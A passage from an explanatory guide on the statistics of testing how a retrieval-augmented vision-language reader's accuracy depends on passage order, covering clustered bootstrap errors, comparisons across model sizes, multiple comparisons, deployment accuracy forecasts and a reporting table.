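A reader's answers to six shuffles of the same question are correlated. If it doesn't recognise the building in a photograph, it will probably fail in most of the orders. Treating 500 questions in six orders as 3,000 independent answers would give a standard error of 0.88 points, less than half the true value of 1.81 here.

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, intervals computed with this mistake contained the true score in only 60 to 72 percent of datasets instead of 95 percent. Resampling whole problems raised that share to about 94 or 95 percent.

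The paired bootstrap follows the same principle. Each row holds all the results for one question, across every k, slot, hardness level, control and reader, so a question drawn twice contributes all its results twice.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that resamples the runs within each question. It suits random orders but not balanced rotation, because a resampled question might include slot 0 three times and omit slot 9.

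The rows can depend on each other too. Several questions may concern the same photograph or Wikipedia article, and a reader that misidentifies the subject will tend to answer them all wrong. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. If the questions form such groups, the experimenter should resample photographs or articles instead of questions.

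The same method can test whether one reader depends on order more than another. Liu and colleagues repeated their InfoSeek experiment with smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The gap between the first and last gold slots was 14.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter version, 16.5 for the 7-billion version and 10.5 for the 32-billion version. They resampled the questions jointly for each pair of readers and computed the difference between their gaps each time. The 32-billion version's gap was 6.0 points smaller than the 7-billion version's (interval 2.0 to 10.3), while the difference between the two smaller versions was well within the noise.

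The analysis itself is worth testing on data with no real effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. In a shuffle test, the experimenter can run the same saved prompts twice and treat the runs as two readers. If the intervals from this comparison often exclude zero, they are too narrow.

A test with many slots, set sizes and readers also produces many comparisons, and some will probably look significant by chance. In fifty comparisons with no real difference, we would expect two or three to do so. Liu and colleagues reported about fifty without correcting for their number, although their main gaps were large enough to survive any standard correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired analysis to any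 number of models and recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. Choosing a few main comparisons in advance, such as first slot against last at k = 10, limits the problem.

### From the shuffle average to a working system

To estimate a particular system's accuracy, the experimenter weights each slot by the probability that the retriever places the gold item there, instead of equally as in the shuffle average, and then adds the contribution of cases where the retriever misses the gold item.

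The next table uses the three slot accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek with ten passages. The chances in the second column and the 10 percent accuracy on missed cases are assumptions.

| Gold passage | Assumed chance | Accuracy | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First slot | 50% | 45.2% | 22.60 |
| Middle slot | 20% | 32.3% | 6.46 |
| Last slot | 10% | 28.6% | 2.86 |
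| Missing | 20% | 10% (assumed) | 2.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 33.92 |

The estimate is 33.9 percent. If the system reversed the passages, the chances for the first and last slots would swap and the estimate would fall to 27.3 percent. The reader's shuffle average is the same in both cases, so a designer who relied on it would miss a loss of more than 6 points.

The plain mean of the three measured accuracies, 35.4 percent, is not the shuffle average for ten passages, because it gives the first slot a third of the weight instead of a tenth. If all eight slots between the first and last had the same accuracy as the middle one, the shuffle average would be 33.2 percent.

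The estimate also assumes that three slots can represent ten, that each prompt has at most one gold passage, and that questions are equally hard wherever the retriever ranks their gold passage. The last assumption makes the forecast too low for the pipeline of Liu and colleagues. Even if every retrieved gold passage were in slot 0, the slot accuracy from the full set would give a forecast of 28.6 percent, but the reader scored 29.8 percent. Measuring slot accuracy only on questions whose gold item the retriever found avoids this error. The assumed 10 percent for the missed cases is at least close to the 11 percent calculated earlier for this pipeline.

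The forecast also needs an uncertainty interval, which a bootstrap can provide. Each row can include the retriever's rank for the gold item, so that every resample gives new estimates of both the accuracies and the chance of the gold item landing in each position.

### What to report

A report should give the exact prompt, including the positions of the image and the question, because the intervals cover only the variation that the test sampled. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined evaluations graded by a language model. In two applications, ordinary standard errors, which ignored choices such as the prompt's wording and the grading model, were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

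| Result | Details to give with it | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by k and slot | Number of questions per slot, distractor hardness | How added distractors and the gold item's position affect this reader |
| Shuffle average | Number of orders, random or balanced | Which reader is more accurate when every gold slot is equally likely |
| Order spread | Slots compared, and whether the experimenter chose them in advance | How much accuracy depends on the gold item's position |
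| Flip rate | Number of orders, and the rate for the same number of runs in one order | How often order changes an answer, for better or worse |
| No evidence, gold only, distractors only | Shares of correct, wrong and declined answers | What the evidence adds, what distractors cost, and whether the reader declines when it should |
| Filler of equal length | Type of filler, position of the gold item | Whether length or content causes the loss |
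| Deployment estimate | Placement chances, missed cases, assumptions | Roughly how accurate one particular system will be |
| 95 percent intervals | Unit of resampling, number of comparisons | Whether chance could explain a difference, but not that a non-significant difference is zero |
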